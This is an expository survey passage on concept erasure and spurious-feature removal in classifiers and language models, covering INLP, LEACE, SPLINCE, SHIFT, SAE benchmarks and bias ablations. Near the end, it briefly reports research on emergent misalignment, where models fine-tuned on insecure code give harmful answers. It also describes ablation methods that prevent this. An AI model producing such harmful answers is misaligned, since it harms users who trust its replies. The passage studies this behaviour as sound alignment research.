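A larger drop doesn't prove that a model relies more on the remaining shortcut. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) analysed a linear classifier in which each cue pushes the answer towards or away from the correct label. The strength of that push is the cue's salience, which in the logistic version of the model is the log-odds that the cue matches the label in training. The classifier gets a group right if the cues pointing to the correct label have more total salience than the misleading ones.

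With the 95% match rate in UrbanCars, each shortcut would have a salience of $\ln(0.95/0.05) \approx 2.9$. Suppose the car itself has a salience of 1. When only the object is misleading, the total is $1 + 2.9 - 2.9 = 1$, so the model answers correctly. If the model stops using the background, the total becomes $1 - 2.9 = -1.9$ and it answers incorrectly. The object has the same weight as before, but the background no longer cancels it. Alavi calls this the loss of accidental support. It occurs exactly when the group's total was positive but no larger than the salience of the removed shortcut.

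In Khani and Liang's example, removing one cue increases the weight on the other. The weights stay fixed in Alavi's logistic model because the shortcuts are independent of each other given the label. The shortcuts in UrbanCars are also independent given the label, so losing the removed cue's support could explain much of what Li and colleagues observed.

Alavi also proved that worst-group accuracy never falls in this model as training covers more shortcuts. When both shortcuts are misleading, removing the background improves the total from −4.9 to −1.9. Removing every shortcut isn't always necessary, since the classifier gets every group right once the core cue outweighs the remaining shortcuts combined.

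Experiments on deep networks mostly gave similar results. Alavi pasted bird photographs onto land or water scenes and added a watermark to some of the images. Editing the training images to randomize a shortcut kept the model from relying on it.

| Shortcuts randomized | Accuracy when only the background misleads | Accuracy when only the watermark misleads | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
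| None | 91.9% | 97.3% | 66.5% |
| Background | not compared here | 93.5% | 93.4% |
| Watermark | 86.2% | not compared here | 85.8% |
| Both | not compared here | not compared here | 98.2% |

The losses were larger when there were more shortcuts. In a test on cat and dog pictures with eight artificial shortcuts, randomizing four of them reduced accuracy by 42.4 points on images where only the other four were misleading. Changing one shortcut at a time often failed to reveal any of the eight, because the remaining shortcuts together outweighed it.

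One prediction failed in a version with four shortcuts. Accuracy should not have changed for groups in which every misleading shortcut had already been randomized, but it fell by 8.5 points. The animals themselves were hard to recognize, and the model had needed helpful shortcuts to get some answers right.

Careless edits can also push a model towards the remaining shortcut. Alavi randomized the backgrounds of the bird photographs but let 5% of the edits replace the bird with one of the other class without changing the label. Worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4% because the birds now predicted the label less reliably, while the watermark still predicted it.

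### Removing one bias from a pretrained model

Recent methods often edit the representations of a large pretrained model instead of retraining it. This can work well when there is a single shortcut. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Samples Speak*, removed spurious features from a frozen model's representations and refitted the classifier. This improved worst-group accuracy by about 20% on average across five datasets, but their theory assumes only one spurious attribute.

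Results on UrbanCars are more mixed. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026) found that every method that asked a language model to name the unwanted attribute did worse than a linear classifier with no debiasing, even in overall accuracy. The paper's own method reached 81.2% accuracy on the hardest combination of background and object, about 42 points above that classifier, so the other methods' failures were due to the methods themselves and not to an unavoidable trade-off. In *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders*, Bărbălau, Păduraru and colleagues (2025) used autoencoder features to remove gender from image representations, but they say they did not address whether this might amplify other biases.

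In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) looked for such side effects in ten language models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They used four methods to reduce bias about gender, race, religion or profession, for a total of 160 runs. Two of the methods projected a bias direction out of the activations, one edited the weights, and one added instructions to the prompt. The main score combined how well a model recognized sensible sentences with how evenly it chose between stereotypes and their opposites.

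The score for the targeted bias improved significantly in only 20.6% of the runs, while scores for the other three biases worsened significantly in 31.5% of the comparisons. Since the score also measures coherence, some of this worsening may be a general loss of language ability rather than a shift from one bias to another. The religion score is noisy because it is based on only 78 examples.

Chand and colleagues attribute the side effects to overlapping representations of the attributes, though they did not test this explanation. The two projection methods leave the model's weights unchanged, so their side effects can't come from training that raised the weights on other cues. Projection could still remove information that several attributes share, or a term that had been offsetting another bias, as ablating employer prestige did in the earlier example.

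## How erasure guided by a trained probe can damage a sound classifier

Chand and colleagues measured side effects in models that were already biased, but erasure can also harm a classifier that never used the unwanted concept. Many erasers locate a concept by training a probe to predict it, and the probe may rely on features that the classifier needs for its task.

### Two methods that depend on a probe

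Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative null-space projection (INLP), which repeats three steps:

1. Train a linear probe, with weight vector w, to predict the concept from the model's representations, x.
2. Remove the direction w from every representation:
$$x' = x - \frac{w \cdot x}{w \cdot w}\,w.$$
The probe now gives every input the same score.
3. Train a new probe on the result. If it does better than always guessing the most common value, return to step 2.

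For a yes-or-no concept, each round of INLP removes one dimension. One round is rarely enough, because several directions usually carry traces of the concept. On a set of word vectors, a linear classifier could tell male-associated words from female-associated ones with 100% accuracy before INLP and 49.3% after 35 rounds. A small neural network still reached 85% after those rounds. To make a classifier fairer, Ravfogel and colleagues apply INLP just before its final layer and then refit that layer.

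Adversarial removal trains the probe and the main classifier at the same time, on a representation that both of them share. The probe learns to predict the concept. The encoder, which computes the representation, learns to help the main classifier and hinder the probe by minimizing

$$L_{\text{task}} - L_{\text{probe}},$$

where each L is the loss of one classifier. Training succeeds, in theory, when the probe can only guess. In practice it is unstable, and a new classifier with the same design as the probe can often still recover the concept.

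Both methods treat the probe's performance as a measure of how much of the concept's own features remains. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that this can fail even under ideal conditions.

### Why a perfect probe still uses task features

Kumar and colleagues assume that the representation keeps task features and concept features separate, and that the concept features predict the concept perfectly. A probe then gains no accuracy from the task features, but many different probes would classify every training example correctly, and the training method determines which one results. A maximum-margin classifier uses the boundary farthest from the nearest training examples, and logistic regression approaches the same boundary if trained long enough on such data. Kumar and colleagues prove that this probe gives some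 weight to the task features if those features also separate the concept's values among the examples nearest to the ideal boundary.

The paper illustrates this with one feature for profession and one for gender. A positive profession feature indicates a professor, and a negative one indicates a nurse. A positive gender feature indicates a man, and a negative one indicates a woman. The numbers below are not from the paper.

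| Person | Profession cue | Gender cue | Profession cue after one round of INLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical male professor | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Typical female nurse | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Female professor | 1 | −3 | 2 |
| Male nurse | −1 | 3 | −2 |
| New male professor | 1 | 3 | −1 |

Suppose the first four people are the training data. A classifier that uses only the profession cue gets everyone's profession right. A probe that uses only the gender cue gets everyone's gender right, and the people nearest its boundary are at a distance of 1. A probe that adds the two cues also gets everyone's gender right, but all four people are at a distance of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ from its boundary. The maximum-margin probe therefore gives the profession cue as much weight as the gender cue.

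On a graph with the gender cue, g, on the horizontal axis and the profession cue, m, on the vertical axis, an ideal probe would measure only horizontal position. The trained probe measures position along a diagonal instead. INLP then projects every point onto the perpendicular diagonal, which changes the profession cue from m to $(m - g)/2$.

Before the projection, gender did not affect the profession classifier's predictions. The projection leaves the classifier's weights unchanged, but the classifier can no longer classify the typical male professor or the typical female nurse. It classifies the female professor correctly but labels the new male professor a nurse, although their profession cues were equal and their gender cues equally strong.

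The remaining dimension still helps to predict gender, since the female professor is at one end and the male nurse at the other. A second round of INLP therefore removes it too, leaving no dimensions.

Kumar and colleagues proved a general version of this result. The first projection either mixes task and concept features or, if the probe uses only task features, damages those and leaves the concept features unchanged. Later projections can't reverse the damage, and enough of them can reduce every representation to zero.

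Adversarial removal can fail in a different way, as another made-up example shows. Let the female professor have a profession cue of 3 and a gender cue of −1, let the male nurse have cues of −3 and 1, and let all four kinds of people be equally common. The encoder has to compress the two cues into one number. If it passes on only profession, the people nearest the boundary between professions are 1 away from it. If it adds the cues, everyone is 1.41 away. The two professors then have identical scores, and so do the two nurses, so the probe can only guess their gender. The encoder that uses gender therefore does better on both parts of the training objective. Kumar and colleagues proved that such an encoder can match the probe accuracy of one that uses only task features and have a larger margin on the task.

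### Experiments on classifiers that ignored the concept

The proofs assume a fixed representation with neatly separated features, which real models don't have. To test trained models, Kumar and colleagues trained classifiers only on examples with the same concept value, so the classifiers ignored the concept. They then froze each classifier and ran INLP on its representations. An ideal eraser would have left the classifier's answers unchanged.

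They varied how often the task label matched the concept label, from 50% of examples (no correlation) upwards.

| Data | Task | Concept to remove | Accuracy after INLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence contradicts another | Negation words such as "nobody" | Random guessing at every level of correlation above none |
| Twitter-PAN16 | Whether a tweet mentions another user | Author's gender | Below 60% at every level above none |
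| Twitter-AAE | Whether a tweet is positive or negative | Author's race | Below 60% at every level above none |
| Synthetic text | Whether a sentence contains a number word | Sentence length | Random guessing at every level |

A common precaution is to stop INLP when task accuracy starts to drop. On synthetic text where the task and concept labels matched 80% of the time, accuracy began to drop around the seventh projection. Stopping then would have left a classifier that relied more on sentence length, the unwanted concept, than it did before INLP. By that point, changing a sentence's length shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points.

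Adversarial removal did no better. A MultiNLI classifier that had ignored negation words came to rely on them during adversarial training, at every level of correlation between negation and contradiction. Kumar and colleagues judged this from its accuracy on examples that broke the correlation. When they trained classifiers with an adversary from the start, reliance on the concept being removed fell on MultiNLI but didn't disappear, and it hardly changed on the two Twitter datasets. On synthetic text, adversarial training produced a reliance on length that ordinary training had not.

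The probes caused only some of the damage from INLP. If profession and gender match in 80% of cases, anyone who can read a person's profession from a representation can guess their gender with 80% accuracy. INLP continues until no linear probe beats guessing, so it has to remove or offset the profession signal however good its probes are. This may be why the MultiNLI classifier survived only when there was no correlation. The correlation can't explain the damage in the first two-cue example, where the maximum-margin probe doesn't depend on how common each kind of person is, so INLP would do the same harm if profession and gender were uncorrelated.

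Ravfogel and colleagues had already partly addressed this problem by training the gender probe in each round only on people from one randomly chosen profession. This works perfectly in the two-cue example, because the professors differ only in their gender cues, so profession doesn't help the probe predict gender. In real data, task features also vary among people with the same profession, so the probe could still use some of them.

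### What amnesic probing can infer

Researchers also erase concepts to find out what a model uses. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used INLP to remove grammatical properties from BERT's representations and measured how much worse the model became at predicting words. They took a large drop as evidence that BERT uses the property. A probe could detect the starts and ends of phrases with 83–85% accuracy, but removing this information did not make BERT worse at predicting words. They concluded that the model wasn't using it at the layer where they removed it.

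Researchers who use amnesic probing infer that a classifier used a concept if removing the concept damages the classifier. Kumar and colleagues' experiments undermine this inference, because INLP damaged classifiers that didn't use the concept it was removing.

Elazar and colleagues had anticipated some of this and included two controls. They compared each result with the effect of removing the same number of random directions. They also gave the model the correct value of the removed property and retrained its later layers, to see whether its accuracy recovered. When they removed syntactic dependencies (the grammatical roles of words), accuracy recovered to only 73.8%, compared with 94.1% originally. INLP had removed 738 of the 768 dimensions, and they acknowledged that it must have removed other features too.

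Neither control rules out the problem that Kumar and colleagues describe. Random directions are less likely than a probe's directions to line up with task features. And if the concept correlates with the task, supplying its correct value can restore some accuracy even in a model that never used the concept.

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiments with INLP and two erasers that don't train probes. The table shows BERT's accuracy at predicting words, which was 94.1% before any removal.

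| Property removed | INLP | As many random directions | LEACE | As many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic dependencies | 8.7% | 4.7% | 86.8% | 93.7% |
| Detailed parts of speech | 14.6% | 4.9% | 71.0% | 94.0% |
| Broad parts of speech | 73.0% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 94.0% |

For two of the three properties, INLP did less damage than random removal, so its results don't show whether BERT uses them. LEACE did more damage than random removal in all three cases. The size of the effect also depended on the eraser. Removing syntactic dependencies lowered performance by 85 percentage points with INLP and only 7 with LEACE.

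Much of INLP's damage probably comes from running it for too many rounds. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that a single projection along the difference between group averages hides gender from linear classifiers about as well as many rounds of INLP. Most of INLP's other effects on word vectors appeared after it had hidden gender, and random projections applied from that point on had similar effects.

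Even erasers with a closed formula can differ in how much they damage a model. Belrose and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from every layer of the language model LLaMA 7B. Its prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE and to 3.24 with an older method called SAL. Both methods prevent linear classifiers from detecting part of speech, so a test using only SAL would have overstated how much the model depends on it.

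### Erasers that don't train a probe

Belrose and colleagues accept Kumar and colleagues' criticism of INLP and present LEACE as a way to avoid needless damage. LEACE uses averages and covariances to calculate what to remove, so the few examples nearest to a boundary don't determine the result.

In the first two-cue example, LEACE leaves the profession cue unchanged if the four kinds of people are equally common, because the task and concept are then uncorrelated. If typical male professors and typical female nurses each make up 40% of the data, and the other two kinds 10% each, LEACE changes the cue from m to $0.7m - 0.3g$. The frozen classifier still gets all four kinds right, but it now classifies the new male professor as a nurse. LEACE does less harm than INLP here but, like INLP, it makes a classifier that ignored gender depend on it. Amnesic probing with LEACE can therefore still make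 a correlated property look like one the model uses.

Holstege and colleagues designed an eraser, now known as SPLINCE, to preserve information about the task. Like LEACE, it removes all covariance between the representation and the concept. It also keeps the covariance between the representation and the task label the same, and makes the smallest change to the representation that meets both conditions. No solution exists if the task and the concept covary with the representation along the same direction.

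SPLINCE was tested against LEACE on predicting from biographies whether someone was a professor, after erasing gender. The more strongly gender and being a professor were correlated in the training data, the more SPLINCE outperformed LEACE on test data without that correlation, in both overall and worst-group accuracy. This required regularisation when refitting the final layer, since the two methods otherwise give identical predictions.

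Researchers tried to remove gender stereotypes about professions from frozen Llama models while keeping factual information, such as that a waitress is a woman. They estimated how much a one-unit increase in a word's stereotype or factual score multiplied the odds of the model continuing with "he" rather than "she".

| Model | Score | Original | LEACE | SPLINCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Stereotype | 3.59 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
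| Llama 2 7B | Factual | 15.71 | 12.14 | 24.27 |
| Llama 3 8B | Stereotype | 3.98 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3 8B | Factual | 19.02 | 7.68 | 13.43 |

Both methods nearly eliminated the influence of stereotypes, and SPLINCE kept more of the factual influence. In Llama 2 7B, however, the factual influence became much stronger than it was originally, so preserving a covariance doesn't guarantee that the model's behaviour stays the same. SPLINCE also sometimes failed in a model's middle layers, and Holstege and colleagues have no theory of when it should outperform LEACE.

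### The limit when concept and task are entangled

No eraser can both perfectly hide a concept and perfectly preserve a task that correlates with it. As in the example of film ratings and genres, a classifier that is always right reveals something about any attribute that correlates with the label.

When a concept is correlated with the task, an eraser that keeps a useful task signal must still reveal the concept among some examples with the same task label. In the two-cue example with 80% typical people, LEACE gives men and women the same average profession cue of zero. To do so, it gives female professors a cue of 1.6 and typical male professors only 0.4, so gender is easy to read among professors. SPLINCE has the same problem, as He and colleagues proved. So does even a perfect nonlinear eraser, whose output is independent of the concept, if that output is still informative about the task.

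They therefore proposed a version of LEACE that equalizes the group averages within each task label. In the two-cue example, it removes the gender cue and leaves the profession cue unchanged. On their chest X-rays, this method recovered about three quarters of the accuracy that the linear classifier for collapsed lungs had lost with ordinary LEACE. Among patients with the same diagnosis, chest tubes were about as detectable as with ordinary LEACE (0.767 compared with 0.771). Across the whole population, the tubes became easier to detect, because the diagnosis predicts who has one.

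The advantage depends on a strong correlation between the attributes. He and colleagues also tested 85 pairs of attributes in celebrity photographs, most of them weakly correlated. Their method clearly reduced the damage from erasure for the most strongly correlated third, but the improvement across all pairs did not pass the statistical test they had set in advance.

Recent nonlinear erasers have the same limit. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) derives how much information an eraser can keep while hiding a concept perfectly. Its method requires knowing the distribution of the representations, which is hard to estimate from small datasets.

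In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) train an encoder to produce a representation that is independent of the concept, and a decoder to rebuild the original from that representation and the concept's value. They prove that if both parts work perfectly, the erased representation keeps everything except the concept. The proof assumes that everything else in the original is independent of the concept, and they state that perfect erasure and perfect preservation are otherwise incompatible. In their simulations, slight dependence caused only slight losses. They also report that, in experiments on biographies, their method achieved a better trade-off between predicting profession and hiding gender than competing methods. Profession and gender correlate in that data, so the proof doesn't cover this result.

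*MUtE* (Saillenfest, 2026) predicts each input's group and applies a separate reversible transformation to each group, so that the groups end up with the same distribution. The theory assumes that these predictions are always right. On the biographies, accuracy fell from 80.0% to 70.2%, and the typical gap between men and women in how often their profession was correctly recognised fell from 0.164 to 0.091. KRaM, an older nonlinear method, reduced the gap to 0.056, but its accuracy was only 51.2%. Saillenfest warns that erasing one attribute may make a model more likely to use proxies for it.

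*MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) still relies on a trained probe but restricts what it can change. For each representation, the method finds the nearest neighbours among representations of natural inputs and the main directions in which these vary. It then moves the representation in small steps along only those directions to hide the concept, retraining the probe every eight rounds. Across 119 text and image settings, adding this procedure to earlier erasers hid the concept better with little harm to other concepts. The restriction keeps edited representations realistic, but it doesn't stop the probe from using task features. If profession and gender vary together in natural text, the permitted directions will include ones that change both.

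## Experiments that ablate internal features of language models

Erasing a concept with a probe requires someone to have named the concept and labelled examples of it. Marks and colleagues designed SHIFT for cases where nobody has such labels, or even knows which unwanted signal a classifier uses.

### How SHIFT works

The method needs a classifier built on a language model, its training data, and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for the model's components. It has four steps:

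1. Estimate how much each SAE feature contributes to the classifier's accuracy, and keep the features with the largest effects.
2. Look at the texts on which each of these features is most active, and judge whether the feature is relevant to the task.
3. Ablate the features judged irrelevant by setting them to zero.
4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the same data with those features still ablated.

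In the first step, the effect of a feature a on an input x is

$$m(x \mid do(a = 0)) - m(x),$$

where m is the negative log of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. Measuring this exactly would mean running the model again for every feature. Marks and colleagues therefore estimate it from the slope of m with respect to the feature, averaged over ten points between zero and the feature's actual value.

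SHIFT is ablation if it stops after the third step, because the classifier's weights don't change. Adding the fourth step makes it a form of dropping.

The test used the two classifiers trained only on male professors and female nurses, one built on Pythia-70M and the other on Gemma-2-2B, a larger model from Google. The first step found 67 features for Pythia, of which the researchers judged 55 irrelevant, and 46 for Gemma, of which they judged 43 irrelevant. The table shows results on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. If a classifier ignored gender, its predictions would match gender 50% of the time.

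| Classifier | Pythia: matches gender | Pythia: worst-group accuracy | Gemma: matches gender | Gemma: worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.4% | 24.4% | 81.9% | 18.2% |
| As many random features ablated | 87.5% | 24.4% | 82.3% | 18.0% |
| SHIFT without retraining | 54.0% | 76.0% | 51.5% | 50.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 52.0% | 89.0% | 52.4% | 92.9% |
| Neurons ablated instead of features | 73.2% | 41.5% | 84.3% | 5.6% |
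| Trained on balanced data | 49.4% | 91.9% | 50.6% | 93.1% |

After ablation alone, gender had almost no effect on the predictions of Gemma's classifier, but its accuracy on the group it classified worst was no better than chance. Its remaining weights had been fitted with the gender features included. After retraining, it did almost as well as a classifier trained on balanced data.

Marks and colleagues also ablated neurons in Gemma. They used the balanced data to find the 43 neurons that contributed most to predicting gender, and set each to its mean activation. The classifier's predictions then tracked gender slightly more than before, and its worst-group accuracy fell by more than two thirds. The same neurons also helped it to recognise professions, so the ablation removed wanted and unwanted signals together. The ablation backfired even though the researchers had chosen the neurons using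 labels that SHIFT does not need.

### Why retraining did not bring gender back

It is surprising that the retraining worked, because the training data still contained only male professors and female nurses. If the ablated activations had still strongly encoded gender, the new classifier could have used it to classify every training example correctly.

A made-up example suggests an explanation. Let a profession cue be 1 for professors and −1 for nurses, and let a gender cue be s for men and −s for women. On the confounded data, a maximum-margin classifier weights the cues in proportion to their strengths, 1 and s. Its score for a female professor is then

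$$1 \times 1 + s \times (-s) = 1 - s^2,$$

where a positive score means "professor". If s is 2, the score is −3 and the classifier calls her a nurse. If ablation reduces s to 0.3 and the classifier is fitted again, the score is 0.91 and the answer is right. Anyone could still read her gender from the second cue, but the classifier hardly uses it. Retraining even reduces the influence of gender in this example. With the old weights of 1 and 2, the weakened gender cue would still have 60% as much influence as the profession cue, compared with 9% after the refit.

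Retraining is therefore safe in the example as long as ablation leaves the gender cue weaker than the profession cue. An overseer who also deleted most of the profession features could make the model rely on gender again by retraining it. Refitting also undid much of the benefit when Belrose and colleagues erased gender with LEACE.

### Whether the test was too easy

Gender is unusually easy to remove from these biographies because a few words, such as "she" and "his", convey so much of it. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, 2024) repeated the Pythia test with autoencoders in different parts of the model. Ablating gender features throughout the model raised accuracy from 59% to 88%. Ablating them only in the embeddings, which represent individual words before the model combines them, raised it to 86%.

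Critics pressing this point in 2025 found that ablating only the 10 word-level features among Marks and colleagues' 55 gave 85.6% accuracy and 72.3% worst-group accuracy, compared with 88.5% and 76.0% for the full set. Ablating only the other 45 gave a worst-group accuracy of 58.5%. The critics also deleted pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies and trained a new classifier on the same confounded data. It reached 93.7% accuracy and 89.2% worst-group accuracy, which matches SHIFT with retraining and needs no autoencoder. That classifier used the model's first layer, while one that used the fourth layer, as in the original test, reached only 86.5% accuracy.

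Marks agreed that the simpler method did as well on this task. The experiment still showed that ablation removed enough gender information to keep the classifier from learning the same rule again. But Marks worried that SHIFT may have worked only because it amounted to deleting gendered words, in which case it could fail wherever word deletion fails. Marks saw only very weak evidence that it would work more generally. SHIFT still has the advantage that it can reveal a cue nobody had noticed, whereas a person who deletes words has to know which ones to look for.

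The task is also easy from a causal point of view. A biography usually makes clear whether someone is a nurse or a professor, so the classifier doesn't need gender to correct for errors in its other features. Ablation also changed nothing in the employer prestige example when the model measured ability perfectly. A harder test would use a label that the remaining features predict only roughly.

### Benchmarks for removing spurious correlations

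Karvonen and colleagues turned SHIFT into an automatic score for comparing autoencoders, called spurious correlation removal. A language model takes over the job of judging features, or the program simply ablates the features that contribute most to predicting the unwanted label. The score is

$$\frac{A_{\text{ablated}} - A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{biased}}},$$

where each A is an accuracy on balanced data and the oracle is a classifier trained directly on the intended label. A score of 1 means that ablation recovered all the accuracy that the spurious correlation had cost. A negative score means that it made the classifier worse. By this formula, SHIFT without retraining would score about 0.86 on Pythia and 0.30 on Gemma in Marks and colleagues' experiment, and ablating Gemma's neurons would score −0.10.

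The score became part of *SAEBench* (2025), a standard set of tests for autoencoders, and researchers still use it. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) specifies that the biased classifier is not retrained after the ablation, so the score covers only the first three steps of SHIFT. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, cite the score as evidence for a new way of training autoencoders. Their method scored higher than standard training in every comparison on a Pythia model, but on Gemma-2-2B it did so only for autoencoders that use more than about 110 features per input.

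A high score shows that an autoencoder separates two concepts, either of which people may want to keep. When Karvonen and colleagues trained a classifier on Gemma-2-2B with male professors and female nurses, it mostly used profession, with 86% accuracy on profession and 64% on gender. They therefore ablated profession features to improve its gender accuracy, which rose to 83%. Marks and colleagues' classifier for the same model and professions had mostly used gender. Karvonen and colleagues found that batch size and learning rate affected which signal a classifier picked up, so a classifier's bias can depend on training settings unrelated to the task.

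Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, advises against using the score at all. Chanin tested it on artificial activations built from 16,384 known features, so that what an autoencoder learned could be checked against the true features. The test compared 35 trained autoencoders with a perfect one made from the true features. With 10 features ablated, 11 of the trained autoencoders scored higher than the perfect one, though the score still correlated at 0.65 with how closely the learned directions matched the true ones. The correlation was −0.15 with 100 features ablated and −0.64 with 500, so better autoencoders tended to get lower scores.

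One possible reason is that a perfect autoencoder needs only one feature to represent the spurious property in Chanin's test. A rule that always ablates ten features then removes nine others, some of which the classifier may need. In a worse autoencoder, the spurious property may be spread over all ten. Chanin did not test this explanation, but if it is right, cleaner features make it more important to stop after ablating only a few features.

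Results on a real language model also conflict. Karvonen and colleagues found that the score rose on average as they trained their autoencoders. In Chanin's tests on Gemma-2-2B, the score fell during training when 500 features were ablated, and for two of the four autoencoders it fell even when only 10 were ablated.

Even a reliable version of the score could be positive when a removal makes the model worse for one group, because it uses average accuracy. SHIFT without retraining raised Gemma's average accuracy from 67.7% to 76.0%, which gives a positive score, but accuracy for one group remained at 50%. Karvonen and colleagues also created a score for side effects. They ablate the features for one class, such as one profession, and subtract the average loss of accuracy on the other classes from the loss on the targeted class. In Chanin's artificial data, this second score had almost no correlation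 with the quality of the learned directions when 10 features were ablated.

### Ablations that increased bias

In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2026) provide the strongest evidence that ablating features can increase bias in a language model. They wanted to remove stereotypes about professions from Gemma-2-9B without making it worse at legitimate tasks, such as recognising which names are typical of which groups. They gave the model lists of eight names or professions and asked it to write a label after each one, such as a race for "janitor" or a level of education for "teacher".

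They measured bias as the distance between the model's answers and a reference distribution:

$$\sum_c P(c)\,\log\frac{P(c)}{R(c)},$$

where P(c) is the share of answers that name category c and R(c) is its share in the reference. For race and gender, the reference gives every category an equal share. For education, it is the actual distribution for each profession according to US labour statistics.

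In each layer, they zeroed the 100 features with the highest scores on one of two measures, attribution or correlation. Attribution estimates how much a feature influences the model's answer, and correlation measures how closely a feature's activity follows a demographic label. They also tried ablating only the features on both lists. They chose all of these features by score, and no person judged any of them irrelevant.

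The table shows how each ablation changed bias in the answers about professions. The researchers had found the race and gender features in tasks about names and the education features in the task about professions.

| Features ablated | Race bias | Gender bias | Education bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| High attribution | −34.2% | −6.1% | +75.5% |
| High correlation | +23.6% | −4.4% | −30.7% |
| On both lists | +96.0% | +0.3% | −5.4% |

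The attribution method cut race bias by about a third and lowered accuracy at matching names to races only from 94.9% to 92.9%. But ablating just the features that appeared on both lists nearly doubled race bias. An overseer would have most reason to delete these features, because they both followed race and influenced the answers.

Perhaps some of the deleted features had been counteracting stereotypes, just as the weight on family connections partly offset employer prestige in the earlier example. Shan and Mueller suggest something similar for a version of the task in which the label comes before the profession. They also cite Sun and colleagues (2025), who found that alignment training can increase implicit bias by making a model less aware of race, and therefore less able to correct for its influence.

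Ablating the high-attribution features for education made the model default to "Bachelor's degree". For teachers, the model answered "Bachelor" 75% of the time and "Master" 25% before the ablation, and always answered "Bachelor" afterward. For counsellors, its answers went from 75% "Master" to 86% "Bachelor". Shan and Mueller call this prior collapse, meaning that the model falls back on the category it saw most often in training. The deleted features may have been mediators that carried the model's knowledge of each profession to its answer, but the experiment did not test this.

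Ablating the correlated features instead spread the answers out. The answers for teachers became 50% "Master", 38% "Bachelor" and 12% "High school". The model had always answered "Doctoral" for lawyers, but after the ablation it did so only 43% of the time. The average bias fell by 30.7%, but the change for lawyers is hardly an improvement, since lawyers in the United States normally need a doctoral-level law degree.

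The examples of single professions are based on very little data. Each profession appeared only eight times in a task, so the change for teachers amounts to two answers. The averages are more reliable because they cover 41 professions.

Some ablations reduced one bias and increased another. Deleting features with high attribution in the task about race and professions cut race bias by 23.1% but raised education bias by 19%. The equivalent ablation for gender cut gender bias by 3.5% and raised education bias by 34%. The ablation that reduced race bias by a third on average made answers about engineers, developers and sheriffs much less skewed but answers about janitors and carpenters more skewed.

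The successful race ablation didn't work after a small change to the prompt, which required the model to write the label before the name or profession. With this prompt, the race ablations made the model worse at recognising names and increased race bias. A feature's role can therefore depend on the format of the task, so an overseer who tests a removal with only one prompt may miss harm that appears with another.

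Gender ablations worked better outside the original task. Shan and Mueller tried them on Winogender, a set of sentences in which the model must work out whom a pronoun refers to. With the attribution method, accuracy rose from 69.6% to 79.6% on sentences that contradict an occupational stereotype, and from 78.5% to 81.4% overall. The other ways of choosing features, including the one that had slightly increased gender bias in the list task, produced almost the same gains.

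### Ablating a concept during fine-tuning

A developer can also ablate a feature during training. Casademunt and colleagues (2025) developed concept ablation fine-tuning, which removes a direction from the activations at every training step, so the model has to learn the task without it. This is closer to dropping a feature than to ablating it after training, because the weights adapt to the feature's absence.

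Two experiments suggest that the effect of ablating features depends on when it is done. *Learning from Negative Examples* (2025) studied a model that had picked up unwanted behaviour from training examples that warned against it. Setting four related features to zero after training left the rate of this behaviour at 88%. Keeping the identified features at zero during fine-tuning reduced it to 0%, with a modest loss of coding ability. The paper attributes the failure after training to redundancy, since other features could still produce the behaviour, but four features may also have been too few.

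The other experiment concerns emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, starts to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified a small set of directions linked to this change. Removing them throughout fine-tuning prevented the broad misalignment, while removing the same number of random directions left the misalignment rate at 27.5%. The identified directions overlapped with one associated with the model's usual assistant behaviour, so removing them might have prevented misalignment by damaging that behaviour in general. The researchers checked this by excluding the overlap, and the result stayed the same.

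Fine-tuning a model without a concept may also carry the main risk of dropping a feature. The model could learn to rely on a proxy for the concept, just as a refitted regression gives more weight to whatever was correlated with the missing feature.

Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, object to concept ablation for another reason. In their causal diagram, how people assemble a fine-tuning dataset is a common cause of the task and an unwanted trait in the examples. The insecure code, for instance, came from instructions to hide the vulnerabilities as a malicious programmer would. When other researchers presented the same kind of code as teaching material, the broad misalignment didn't appear. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues conclude that developers should remove the correlation between task and trait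 but keep the model's representation of the trait, which the model may need for legitimate purposes.

Their method, GRASP, starts with a trial run of ordinary fine-tuning. For each part of the model that the run changed, they find the single strongest pattern in the weight changes, described by an output direction u and an input direction v. They discard the trial model and fine-tune again from the start, subtracting this pattern from every gradient g:

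$$g' = g - \langle g,\, uv^\top\rangle\, uv^\top.$$

The model keeps what it had already learned about the trait but can't learn to rely on it further along that pattern. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues prove that this removes most of the spurious signal and little of the task signal if the trait is the same in all the examples, the task is varied, and the trait affects the weights much more strongly than the task. If the task had the stronger effect, the method could remove part of the task signal instead.

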